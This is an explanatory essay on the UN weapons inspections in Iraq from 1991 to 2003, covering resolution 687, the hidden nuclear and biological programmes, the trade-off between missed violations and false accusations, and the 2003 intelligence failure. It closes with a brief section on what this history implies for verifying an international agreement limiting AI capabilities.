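# Iraq weapons inspections and the 2003 intelligence failure as lessons for verifying concealable capabilities, including AI

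## What inspectors in Iraq had to establish, and the two ways to be wrong

From 1991 to 1998, and again in 2002 and 2003, United Nations inspectors tried to verify that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The inspections began after a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in the Gulf War of early 1991. At first, inspectors and intelligence services missed much of what Iraq had. In 2002 and 2003 the American and British governments made the opposite mistake. They asserted that Iraq had active weapons programmes, but the search that followed their invasion found none. This history is relevant to any agreement to limit something a government can hide, including a possible agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI).

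### Resolution 687

The UN Security Council set the inspectors' task in *Resolution 687 (1991)*, which laid out the terms of the formal ceasefire. The resolution passed on 3 April 1991 by twelve votes to one, with Cuba against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose sanctions and authorise force.

Iraq had to accept the "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless, under international supervision" of all its chemical and biological weapons. The ban also covered stocks of agent, components, and every facility for research, development, support or manufacture. The Security Council banned ballistic missiles with a range over 150 kilometres but let Iraq keep shorter-range ones. Iraq also had to renounce nuclear weapons, hand over any material usable in them, and give up the related laboratories and plants. Inspectors therefore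 had to establish both that the existing weapons were gone and that Iraq had no workshop left for making new ones.

Iraq had fifteen days to submit a declaration of the "locations, amounts and types" of everything on the list. The Secretary-General then had 45 days to draw up a plan for inspecting and disposing of the chemical, biological and missile items, and the resolution allowed another 45 days to carry it out once the Council approved it. UN officials expected the work to go quickly, according to *Iraq*, a background paper from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, but the first round of inspections lasted more than seven years.

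The resolution assigned the chemical, biological and missile programmes to a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM). It assigned the nuclear programme to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna organisation that checks whether states divert civil nuclear material to weapons. UNSCOM also gave the IAEA practical help and could name sites for it to visit beyond those on Iraq's list. The IAEA had long experience of routine nuclear inspections, some of it in Iraq. UNSCOM had no such model to copy, because no international system of on-site inspection existed in 1991 for chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles, according to the *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), a history written by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC. In its first months, UNSCOM had no more than a dozen officers and experts at its New York headquarters.

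In May 1991 Iraq and the UN agreed in an exchange of letters that inspectors could go anywhere in the country without notice, whether or not Iraq had declared the site. They could also copy records, interview people, take aerial photographs, and send samples abroad for analysis. AMC Insights (2026), an arms control publication from Uppsala University, lists several factors that affect the strength of a verification system, including how deep the inspectors' access goes, whether an independent third party does the inspecting, and whether inspections happen automatically or only on request. By those measures Iraq's system was very strong on paper, but its effectiveness depended on Iraq's cooperation, which UNMOVIC called "uneven at best".

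In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. UNMOVIC covered the same three fields as UNSCOM, and the IAEA remained responsible for nuclear inspections. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, was led by the United States, not the UN.

The Council also tied disarmament to trade. Its resolution 661 had banned most commerce with Iraq since August 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait. Under resolution 687, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, mainly oil, would end once the Council had approved a compensation fund for victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. A favourable finding by the inspectors could be worth billions of dollars to Iraq, which gave it a reason to comply, but also a reason to fake compliance.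 Any permanent member of the Council could block the agreement, which further weakened the incentive. UNMOVIC later inferred that Iraq's leaders had come to expect sanctions to stay however much they cooperated.

### Outline of events, 1991 to 2004

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 April 1991 | The Security Council adopts resolution 687 |
| May and June 1991 | The IAEA, and then UNSCOM, carry out their first inspections |
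| Summer 1991 | Iraq secretly destroys weapons without inspectors present, an episode known as the unilateral destruction |
| 11 October 1991 | The Council approves long-term monitoring in resolution 715 |
| 26 November 1993 | Iraq accepts resolution 715 |
| 1994 | Regular monitoring begins from a centre in Baghdad |
| 1 July 1995 | Iraq admits that it had an offensive biological weapons programme |
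| August 1995 | Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defects to Jordan; Iraq hands over documents and admits more |
| 16 December 1998 | The inspectors leave, and American and British air strikes follow |
| 17 December 1999 | The Council creates UNMOVIC |
| October 2002 | US intelligence agencies issue an estimate that Iraq has chemical and biological weapons |
| November 2002 | UNMOVIC and the IAEA begin inspections in Iraq |
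| March 2003 | The inspectors withdraw, and the US-led invasion begins |
| Autumn 2004 | The Iraq Survey Group publishes its main report, having found no stockpiles of banned weapons |

### Disarmament and monitoring

Inspectors in Iraq had two jobs. The first was disarmament, which meant finding existing weapons, accounting for them and seeing to their disposal. They also had to monitor whether anyone was currently doing forbidden work, often in factories and laboratories that Iraq could lawfully keep. The distinction between disarmament and monitoring comes from the UN Security Council's *Report of the First Panel* (1999), by an expert group that the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim chaired after the inspections had broken down.

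The main tool of disarmament was the material balance. Inspectors add up what a country bought or made, subtract what it used, destroyed and still holds, and call the remainder unaccounted for. Iraq had imported 819 missiles of prohibited range, and UNSCOM could account for 817. The same method helped expose the biological programme when Iraq could not explain its large imports of growth medium for bacteria. But a balance depends on an accurate opening figure, and *Disarmament* (1999), UNSCOM's final survey of settled and unsettled questions, warned that many of UNSCOM's totals rested on Iraq's own declarations, which inspectors had not always been able to verify. UNSCOM declined to draw up a balance for biological weapons because it had no firm figure for either side.

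UNSCOM monitored dual-use equipment and sites, which had both permitted and forbidden uses. Its list grew to more than 300 places, including pesticide plants, refineries, drug factories and breweries. A vessel that grows yeast can also grow a pathogen, and small-scale production of a biological agent leaves few outward signs. Missiles showed the problem most clearly, because a missile that flies 149 kilometres, just under the permitted limit of 150, uses the same engineering as one that flies 151. Iraq declared a range of 149 kilometres for the Samoud, the missile it was developing in the 1990s.

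UNSCOM used separate teams for monitoring and for finding hidden weapons. It had expected Iraq to make a full disclosure, and all the old weapons to be disposed of, before monitoring became its main work, so it did not design the monitoring system to look for hidden stocks. This made monitoring less intrusive, and it would have been sensible if Iraq had made the disclosure. Because Iraq did not, the monitors were watching factories without knowing for certain what Iraq had learned to make in them or what it might have kept. The Amorim panel concluded that a reinforced monitoring system could also pursue the unanswered questions about the past, using largely the same tools.

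### From declaration to challenge

The UN Security Council approved separate monitoring plans for UNSCOM and the IAEA in October 1991, but Iraq refused to accept them for two years. UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (April 1995) is the easiest account of the working system to follow, though it was written when the inspectors thought better of Iraq's disclosures than they would a few months later.

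Monitoring started with Iraq's declaration of its dual-use sites and equipment, which it had to update every six months. Visiting experts then made a baseline inspection of each site. They recorded what was there and what it could be made to do, put tamper-proof tags on important machines, decided where cameras or air samplers would help, and wrote a protocol for later visits. Later inspectors needed the baseline to tell whether a pipe was new or a room had been emptied.

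Routine monitoring followed, with resident teams returning to check the equipment against the inventory. In the chemical field alone, they tracked 833 tagged items at 20 sites, and Iraq had to give thirty days' notice before moving any of them. For missile production, UNSCOM monitored some 50 "check points", stages that every missile of a given type has to pass through, such as the shaping of a combustion chamber. It also used helicopters and high-flying U-2 aircraft to look for new construction.

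The last step was the challenge inspection, in which inspectors went, with little or no warning, to a place Iraq had not declared or at a time it did not expect. Every earlier step depended to some degree on Iraq's own list. In early 1996, inspectors at an unlisted site found a pilot plant for ammonium perchlorate, a missile propellant ingredient. Iraq should have reported the plant but had not.

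UNSCOM acknowledged large gaps even in this system. Inspectors based in Baghdad needed five or six hours to reach sites in the north and south, which gave Iraq hours of warning. Because Iraq was worried about its national defence, UNSCOM had agreed to check Iraq's operational missiles no more than three times a year, to look at no more than a tenth of them each time, and to send the list ten days ahead. At that rate, UNSCOM estimated, finding illegal changes to a handful of missiles could take up to three years. It also could not count on detecting design work or the building of a few prototypes, even at sites it visited regularly, though it was more confident of noticing the domestic production of a whole missile force. A clean inspection record is therefore stronger evidence against a large weapons programme than against a small one.

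### Missed violations and false accusations

Inspectors can fail to detect a real breach (a missed violation, or false negative) or accuse a party that is complying (a false accusation, or false positive). They risk both errors because they never observe compliance directly. They see evidence such as a gap in an account or a chemical trace on a scrap of warhead, and have to decide how much evidence is enough to raise an alarm.

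In an invented example, inspectors face 100 suspicions, of which 20 concern real breaches and 80 have innocent explanations. Under a strict rule they raise an alarm only on strong evidence, while under a loose rule they also raise one on weaker evidence.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Real breach (20 cases)** | Correct detection: 10 under the strict rule, 18 under the loose rule | Missed violation: 10 under the strict rule, 2 under the loose rule |
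| **Compliance (80 cases)** | False accusation: 4 under the strict rule, 24 under the loose rule | Correct clearance: 76 under the strict rule, 56 under the loose rule |

Loosening the rule moves cases from the right-hand column to the left in both rows, because the inspectors do not know which row a case belongs to. Missed violations fall from 10 to 2, and false accusations rise from 4 to 24. Let *s* be the strength of the evidence and *t* the threshold for an alarm. The rate of missed violations is P(*s* < *t* | breach), and the rate of false accusations is P(*s* ≥ *t* | compliance). Lowering *t* can never raise the first or reduce the second. To reduce both, inspectors need evidence that distinguishes breach from compliance more sharply.

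The share of suspicions that are real also matters. Suppose only 5 of the 100 are real and inspectors keep the loose rule with the same error rates. They will catch four or five breaches and raise 28 or 29 false alarms, so roughly six in seven alarms will be wrong.

UNSCOM raised its standard of proof partway through its work. Until August 1995 it had reported several favourable conclusions to the Council, which it later had to revise because it had reached them by "accepting Iraq's declarations at face value". In those cases it had missed violations. Afterwards it required documents or physical remains before accepting a claim. This was a reasonable response to years of deception, but it also meant that anything Iraq had destroyed and could not document still counted as a possible weapon.

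The burden of proof has a similar effect. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still held banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, saying the Council had put the duty of disclosure on Iraq, which controlled the most important information. Iraq's rule would have cleared a country that hid its weapons successfully, while UNSCOM's rule risked leaving a disarmed country with bad records under suspicion indefinitely.

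The two-by-two table also needs a specific charge, because a state can be guilty of one and innocent of another, as Iraq was in 2002. Iraq had no active chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programme, but UNMOVIC found that it had worked on prohibited missiles while the inspectors were away. It had also given false accounts of its past for years.

*Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) uses a simple model to show that a verification system that gives more ambiguous evidence may still deter more cheating and cause fewer false alarms. Unambiguous evidence, which American officials asked for in their arms control dealings with the Soviet Union, can therefore be the wrong test of a system. Certainty was not possible in Iraq anyway, since the UN Security Council's panel accepted that any country-wide search for things that are easy to hide leaves some doubt.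 The panel repeated an earlier statement that how much doubt to accept "is a policy judgement".

Nuclear arms control has a better record than Iraq might suggest. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the strongest verification systems in wide use have had no known major failures, though weaker predecessors missed some serious violations. But the systems faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and the record leaves out any violations that were never discovered.

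### Capabilities held in software

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called model weights. Developers set the weights through training, which means running the program on examples and repeatedly adjusting the numbers. Training takes compute, the computing power that mostly comes from specialised chips. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model, which means giving it questions or tasks and using its output. Running one copy takes far less hardware than training a large model. Fine-tuning is further training that changes what an existing model can or will do, usually at a small fraction of the original cost.

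Inspectors of an AI agreement would face both of UNSCOM's risks. Large collections of chips fill buildings and draw a lot of power, so counting them is somewhat like counting missiles. Model weights are more like know-how. They fit on a few disks, and a developer who deletes one copy in front of witnesses hasn't shown that there are no others. Inspectors could miss a forbidden model running in an ordinary data centre, or a permitted one that somebody fine-tuned the day after the check. They could as easily accuse the innocent, since the same chips are used for drug research and customer service, and a government with no secret copy has no obvious way to prove it.

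A writer in War on the Rocks, an online publication on defence and foreign policy, argues that each increase in assurance about AI may expose strategically valuable information, while efforts to limit that exposure leave uncertainty. Iraq made a similar but blunter complaint in the 1990s, when it accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States.

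## The nuclear programme that safeguards and intelligence missed before 1991

When the ceasefire inspections began in May 1991, the IAEA already knew about part of Iraq's nuclear establishment. Iraq had belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on their nuclear material. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq twice a year and detected no problems. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret weapons programme. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), by Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors who helped uncover the programme, reports that it employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and may have cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

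### What safeguards covered

Under IAEA safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material and where it keeps it, and inspectors check that none has gone missing. The IAEA found that Iraq had not diverted its declared material. This finding did not cover anything Iraq had left undeclared, but many people took it as an all-clear for the whole country, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Disarming of Iraq*.

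Before the 1991 war, inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, to see two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Together these took up little more than a quarter of the site (Thorne, 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*). Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection after the war, recalls in PNNL's interview series *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that Iraqi escorts had taken earlier inspectors to only two or three facilities. Earth banks 30 to 40 metres high, meant to protect against air attack, hid the rest, including a large development area where Iraq was experimenting with uranium enrichment.

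This narrow view was partly habit. For the first twenty years of comprehensive safeguards, the IAEA concentrated on declared material at declared facilities "as a practical rather than legal matter", according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. The agency could already call for a "special inspection" elsewhere, but Davis and Kay point out that it had never done so. There is no record of any treaty member asking it to look further in Iraq or giving it a reason to.

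The United States knew that a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim was producing uranium concentrate, but the IAEA did not, according to the former inspector Kelley (2023) in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. The IAEA would probably have refused such information, because its directors had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies.

Iraq also cheated at the places inspectors visited. It secretly made fuel in a safeguarded laboratory, irradiated it in a safeguarded reactor and separated about three grams of plutonium from it. It got another three grams from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards. These amounts were far too small for a bomb, but the secret work in the laboratory and reactor shows that inspectors could visit a declared building regularly and still miss forbidden work inside it.

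### The enrichment method that experts had dismissed

A uranium bomb needs a high concentration of uranium-235, a light form of the metal that makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium. Raising that concentration is called enrichment, and Iraq turned to it after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who appears to have headed the programme, told inspectors that the government preferred enrichment to a new reactor because enrichment would leave the country with trained people and dual-use industry.

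Iraq tried several methods of enriching uranium and put most of its effort into electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS). An EMIS machine, or calutron, gives uranium atoms an electric charge, accelerates them into a beam and bends the beam with a magnet. An atom of mass *m* and charge *q*, accelerated through a voltage *V* in a magnetic field *B*, follows a curve of radius *r* = √(2*mV*/*q*)/*B*. The radius is therefore about 0.6 per cent larger for uranium-238 than for the lighter uranium-235. In Iraq's larger machines, with a radius of one metre, the difference is about six millimetres, enough for separate pockets to catch the two isotopes.

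The United States had used calutrons in the Manhattan Project, then dropped them for a more economical process. Iraq started from unclassified American data, added modern computer controls, and had cheap hydroelectric power to run the magnets. Export controls did not cover the parts it needed. The largest were iron magnet cores. Iraq ordered these from Europe as rough castings, to specifications chosen to avoid suspicion, and finished them at home.

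Western intelligence services followed Iraq's purchases for gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that also enrich uranium. Kelley writes that European newspapers often discussed the centrifuge programme. But Iraq had made more progress with EMIS, which intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts had all overlooked. Some specialists found the EMIS programme hard to believe even after inspectors began to uncover it.

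### What US intelligence estimated

In 1989 and 1990 American intelligence knew of only two nuclear locations in Iraq, Tuwaitha and Al Qaim, according to the US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Talking points for briefing to House Energy and Commerce Committee* (1991). The agency officer who prepared them chaired the US government's joint committee on foreign nuclear programmes. According to a national estimate of November 1989, Iraq could probably develop a nuclear device by the mid-to-late 1990s with foreign help.

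In November 1990, a year later, with American troops gathering in the Gulf, the agencies reassessed Iraq's progress. They judged that it would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme. This account comes from *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by a US presidential commission on intelligence.

The agencies also considered whether Iraq could build a bomb faster by using its safeguarded reactor fuel. The fuel contained enough highly enriched uranium for at least one device, and Iraq had the equipment to extract it. The agencies kept to their longer timetable because they assumed there was no crash programme, but Iraq had started one that August. American and UN officials disclosed it only in 1995, when the Los Angeles Times article *Iraq's Rush to Get Nuclear Bomb for Gulf War Disclosed* reported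 that Iraq had aimed to have a bomb by April 1991. British intelligence, however, judged that Iraq did not have enough material, according to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war. Iraq said it had dropped the plan because it expected to be caught. If that is true, safeguards gave some protection to the material they covered.

On 24 April 1991, three weeks before the first inspection, a US Defense Intelligence Agency officer was due to tell Congress that bombing had delayed any Iraqi bomb using domestically produced material until "the next century". Nobody had yet identified the uranium enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, which Iraq had designed to hold 70 large separators. Eight were running when the war began, and Iraq was assembling 17 more. At full design output, which Iraq might never have reached, the plant could have made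 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Iraq was building a duplicate plant at Ash Sharqat.

By its own account, Iraq had produced only about 600 grams of enriched uranium at Tarmiya, with an average enrichment of four per cent. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes the IAEA's later conclusion that a first bomb made from Iraqi-enriched uranium would not have been ready before late 1992. The date in the American estimate was therefore probably several years too late, though in January 1991 Iraq was not close to having a bomb made from uranium it had enriched itself.

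### May and June 1991: power lines, a defector and buried discs

Iraq's first declaration, on 18 April 1991, listed nothing that fell under resolution 687. A second, nine days later, listed nuclear materials and facilities but no enrichment programme. The first inspection team found Tuwaitha in ruins. Besides the bomb damage, the inspectors noticed that Iraqis had stripped buildings of equipment, wrecked some further and spread rubble from elsewhere over the site. Iraqi staff readily helped them find the declared reactor fuel, which had been moved to nearby farmland during the bombing.

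The inspectors found no enrichment machines, but some buildings did not match their supposed uses. A physics laboratory at Tuwaitha had a 7.4-megawatt electricity supply. Iraq described the main hall at Tarmiya as a transformer factory, but it had a supply of more than 100 megawatts and no equipment for shaping metal or winding coils, according to the IAEA's report on the first two inspections, *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991).

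The first inspectors to visit Tarmiya reported that it was a chemical plant with no nuclear purpose. Perricos recalls that a Manhattan Project veteran then sorted their photographs into two piles, one for each of two buildings. The veteran explained that Iraq had meant to enrich uranium to about five per cent in the larger building and to a higher level in the smaller one, as the Americans had done at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

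Two other leads pointed to EMIS. During the first inspection, an Iraqi defector claimed to have worked as an electrical engineer on a huge EMIS project. Just after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis near Tuwaitha digging up large discs that were parts of the magnets.

The second inspection began on 22 June. The next day, Iraqi guards kept the team out of a military site at Abu Ghraib, where inspectors could see crates through the fence and hear heavy machinery moving. When Iraq let them in three days later, the site was empty.

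Iraq had been getting at least six hours' notice of each visit. On 28 June the inspectors gave none and drove straight to a military compound at Fallujah, where the equipment had gone. The guards again refused entry but let some of the team climb a water tower, and from there they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove about 30 kilometres around the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed magnets and vacuum chambers, many of them uncovered. Iraqi security men fired at them and searched them, but they kept the film. Iraq later assembled a substitute convoy, and the team spent two days establishing that it was not the one in the photographs.

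The IAEA concluded from this evidence that Iraq had an undeclared enrichment programme, although laboratories were still analysing the inspectors' samples for direct proof of separation. The inspectors made one important mistake in believing that Tarmiya had never operated. They learned about the eight working separators only after Iraq began to talk.

On 7 July Iraq declared its work on EMIS, centrifuges and chemical enrichment, and soon led inspectors to equipment it had buried in the desert. It also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. On 18 July the IAEA's governing board found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement, according to the agency's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991).

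### September 1991: the documents and the car park

Iraq still denied that it had tried to design a weapon. The enrichment equipment could not prove otherwise, because enriched uranium also has civilian uses. Iraqi officials had been moving the weapons programme's papers since the inspections began, and almost every facility the inspectors entered contained no documents.

Intelligence, mainly American, led the inspectors to two office buildings in central Baghdad. Kelley writes that Americans made up about nine-tenths of the team that raided the buildings, and that many members read Arabic, which they needed to pick out important papers quickly. At the first building, on 23 September, they found reports on the design of an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a core of nuclear material. Iraqi officials took the documents back from the UN vehicles by force and returned only some of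 them that night.

The next morning the team entered the headquarters of Petrochemical 3, the cover name of the weapons programme, across the street from hotels that inspectors had used for months. This time the inspectors refused to give up what they found, and Iraq held them in the car park for four days. They read some documents to their own headquarters over the telephone and photographed others. Iraq complained to the Security Council that the team had exceeded its mandate by copying personnel files. The Council insisted that Iraq comply, and the two sides agreed that each could copy the documents. The inspectors had also smuggled out two progress reports that explicitly described the weapons work.

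In October Iraq admitted the research but said it had taken no political decision to build a bomb, according to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1992). The papers and later inspections showed a large, organised design effort that had not yet produced a workable weapon.

Inspectors learned about the centrifuge programme more slowly. In January 1992 the German government gave the IAEA details of what German firms had sold to Iraq. When confronted with these details, Iraq admitted to most of the purchases and declared 100 tonnes of special steel, enough for several thousand centrifuge rotors. It said it had not declared the steel earlier because melting had destroyed its special properties.

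### Wider rights for the IAEA

None of these leads came from the accounts of declared material, so better accounting alone would not have solved the problem. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years*, a retrospective on the standard safeguards agreement, reports that the IAEA reaffirmed in 1992 that its existing agreements also applied to undeclared material. The agency then separated the reforms it could adopt under those agreements from those that needed new legal authority. The reforms that needed new authority went into the Model Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in 1997. Mayhew (2023) describes the protocol as a reaction to the discovery of Iraq's programme.

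Besides declaring its nuclear material, a state that accepts the protocol must describe every building on a nuclear site, report research on the fuel cycle even where no nuclear material is involved, and declare the manufacture of centrifuge parts and electromagnetic separators. Inspectors can ask for access to any place on a nuclear site, normally at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there on another inspection. They can also ask to take environmental samples at places the state has not declared.

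These rules would have given inspectors access to the area behind the earth banks at Tuwaitha. They would have helped less at Tarmiya, where the IAEA would still have needed a reason to look, such as a satellite picture or a tip. The protocol is also voluntary, and its powers fall well short of those the Security Council imposed on Iraq. An IAEA inspector in PNNL's *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards* calls those powers "dream conditions for verification".

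### Analysts after the surprise

The discoveries also made people more likely to suspect that Iraq was hiding more. In 1992 Davis and Kay thought Iraq might still have a secret centrifuge plant, because the materials it had imported were much more sophisticated than the centrifuges it had handed over. The inference was reasonable, but the Iraq Survey Group later concluded that centrifuge development had essentially ended in 1991.

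US intelligence analysts reacted similarly. *Case Study* calls the extent of the programme a "humbling discovery" and finds that it strongly influenced their assessments through the early 1990s and afterwards. Iraq's continued deception of inspectors added to their concern. In 1994 the agencies agreed that Iraq was determined to rebuild its nuclear programme in secret, though they thought it had not yet begun. By 1997 they still had no firm evidence that it had begun, but said they could not be sure.

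Analysts had good reason to give less weight to a lack of evidence than they had in 1990. How much a fruitless search should reassure anyone depends on how likely it was to find a real programme:

odds of a programme after the search = odds before × P(nothing found | programme) / P(nothing found | no programme)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a weapons programme is as likely to exist as not, and that a search never finds signs of a programme that does not exist. If the search would miss a real programme nine times in ten, finding nothing lowers the probability that one exists only from 50 to 47 per cent. If it would miss one time in ten, the probability falls to 9 per cent. The searches before 1991 were closer to the first case than analysts had realised. Finding nothing should have been stronger evidence once inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq, though it became weaker again after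 they left in 1998.

The commission objected that analysts' suspicion that Iraq still had weapons programmes had "hardened into a presumption", though it did not criticise the suspicion itself. Analysts came to require evidence that Iraq did not have banned weapons, and some, "chastened" by Iraq's earlier deceptions, read contradictory information as a sign of further concealment. The commission also blamed thin intelligence and poor checking of sources, so the surprise of 1991 was only part of the explanation. But according to a later account by the National Intelligence Council, analysts in 2002 worried that they might "again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991". That October most US agencies judged, wrongly, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

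## How UNSCOM uncovered the biological weapons programme, 1991 to 1995

Iraq's biological weapons programme was smaller than its chemical and missile programmes, and Iraq took more trouble to hide it. According to UN records, inspectors had concluded by February 1995 that the programme existed, and Iraq admitted it on 1 July. People often credit Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, with revealing it, but he defected in August, five weeks after Iraq's admission. After he left, Iraq also admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

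### What inspectors missed at Al Hakam

In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons or related items. The first biological weapons inspectors arrived in August. By then Iraq had cleaned its production sites, removed records, rearranged equipment and prepared cover stories, according to UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq*, a later review of the case.

That August, Iraq told the inspectors it had done some military research on bacteria at Salman Pak, south of Baghdad. It handed over 90 unopened vials of bacterial strains bought abroad and said it had used another 13. For almost four years it gave much the same account, saying that ten people had done basic defensive research, written ten papers and stopped in the autumn of 1990.

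The main production plant was Al Hakam, in the desert about 60 kilometres from Baghdad. Iraq had declared it in May 1991 as a civilian site for making vaccines or products such as single-cell protein, an animal feed grown from microbes. Intelligence from UN member states led inspectors only to sites that turned out to have had no part in the programme. The coalition had not bombed Al Hakam during the war, though it had bombed a baby milk factory that it suspected of involvement.

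Inspectors first visited Al Hakam in September 1991. They noticed that air-defence units ringed the site, that some buildings looked like bunkers and stood far apart, and that Iraq had built the plant in a hurry despite a weak economic case. But a foreign laboratory found no biological agents in their samples. The inspectors thought Iraq might have planned Al Hakam as the next stage of a weapons programme, but they had no evidence that it had made anything there. They returned for one limited visit in 1992 and another in 1993.

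Al Hakam's poor safety standards also reassured the inspectors, who were biological weapons experts. The plant had little of the containment equipment that protects workers from dangerous germs, and the inspectors assumed that nobody would produce such germs without it. Iraq later explained that it had accepted a moderate risk of airborne contamination.

In April 1994 a team of 21 inspectors visited 30 sites to prepare for regular monitoring. Tim Trevan, a former UNSCOM official, described their internal report in a book five years later, and *Iraq and Chemical & Biological Warfare* (Guthrie and Perry Robinson, 2007) summarises his account. According to Trevan, the team recommended further monitoring but ruled out weapons production at Al Hakam because the plant lacked proper containment. It also cleared a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Al Dawrah, in the suburbs of Baghdad, where Iraq had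 made botulinum toxin in the two months before the 1991 war. The team believed that UNSCOM now knew everything about Iraq's biological work except technical details. Trevan recalls that this infuriated UNSCOM's biological weapons analysts and some of the team's own members.

Inspectors missed the violation at Al Hakam partly because of their expertise, which led them to expect a weapons plant to meet the standards they knew. Experience in a laboratory or factory also helps to prevent false accusations. Drawing on his time as an UNSCOM inspector in 1998, Yang writes in *Biological Inspections in Iraq* that colleagues with this experience were better at telling an ordinary slip, such as a mislabelled vial, from a sign of weapons work. UNMOVIC later recommended adding specialists in a site's declared business. An expert on single-cell protein could have judged whether Al Hakam's design, staffing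 and budget made sense for a feed factory.

### The growth medium

In the autumn of 1994 UNSCOM reviewed everything it had learned from inspections, foreign governments and talks with Iraq. As part of this review, its staff tried to draw up a material balance of the equipment and growth medium that Iraq had acquired, according to UNSCOM's summary of the investigation in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996). Hospitals use small amounts of growth medium, a nutrient mixture for bacteria, to diagnose infections.

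UNSCOM set out its figures in the same April 1995 report that describes its monitoring system, issued as the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (April 1995). In 1988 a state purchasing office, the Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division, had imported nearly 39,000 kilograms of growth medium. Iraq said the office had bought it for the Ministry of Health, for use in hospital laboratories. But Iraq's own declarations put the hospitals' total use at less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate, the import would have lasted for about two centuries:

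39,000 kg ÷ 200 kg per year = 195 years

The manufacturers guaranteed the medium for only four or five years. In five years the hospitals would have used less than 1,000 kilograms, or under 3 per cent of what Iraq had bought, and the rest would have passed its guarantee date.

| | What hospitals needed | What Iraq imported in 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| **Quantity** | Under 200 kg a year | Nearly 39,000 kg |
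| **Packaging** | Packs of 0.1 to 1 kg, because medium spoils soon after opening | Drums of 25 to 100 kg |
| **Types** | A wide range | A few types, not including those that hospitals used most |
| **Time to use it up** | Four to five years, the guaranteed life | About 195 years at the declared rate |

Iraq replied that the import had been a one-off mistake. A single careless order could explain the wrong quantity, the wrong drums and the wrong types, so UNSCOM needed evidence that one mistake could not explain. It found that Iraq had bought more medium in 1989 and 1990, and it found evidence of further supplies in large packages. The Ministry of Health had also kept placing its own small orders throughout. It bought a few kilograms of two types of medium only months after the purchasing office had imported 2.25 tonnes of the same types.

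Iraq also had to explain where the medium had gone. Inspectors found about 22 of the 39 tonnes still in storage, which left 17 tonnes unaccounted for, enough to supply the hospitals for 85 years. Iraq said it had distributed all 17 tonnes to hospitals in 1989 and that rioters had destroyed every package, along with the paperwork, in the unrest after the Gulf War. By this account, it had sent none to regions that later escaped the riots, such as Baghdad. Nobody had resupplied the hospitals that lost their stocks, although plenty of good medium remained in storage. Iraq produced documents to show that a Ministry of Health warehouse had received the medium, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

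The balance showed that Iraq's account of the medium was false, but not what Iraq had done with the missing 17 tonnes. Some of it might have been wasted, and even if Iraq had used it all to grow bacteria, the figures did not show whether the product had gone into weapons. In April 1995 UNSCOM said only that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought such materials for biological weapons and used part of them to make agents.

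### Equipment, buildings and interviews

UNSCOM also checked Iraq's account with foreign suppliers. One confirmed that the purchasing office had tried to order strains of anthrax known to be particularly suited to weapons, which Iraq flatly denied. In 1989 Iraq had also bought four container-filling machines, which it acknowledged only when inspectors confronted it with evidence. It said they were for a previously undisclosed biological pesticide project at Salman Pak. It claimed that bombing had destroyed the machines but could show no scrap, and it had earlier declared that it had moved all the equipment out of Salman Pak before the bombing began. Iraq had also bought a dryer for this supposed project, but its specifications suited a weapon rather than a pesticide.

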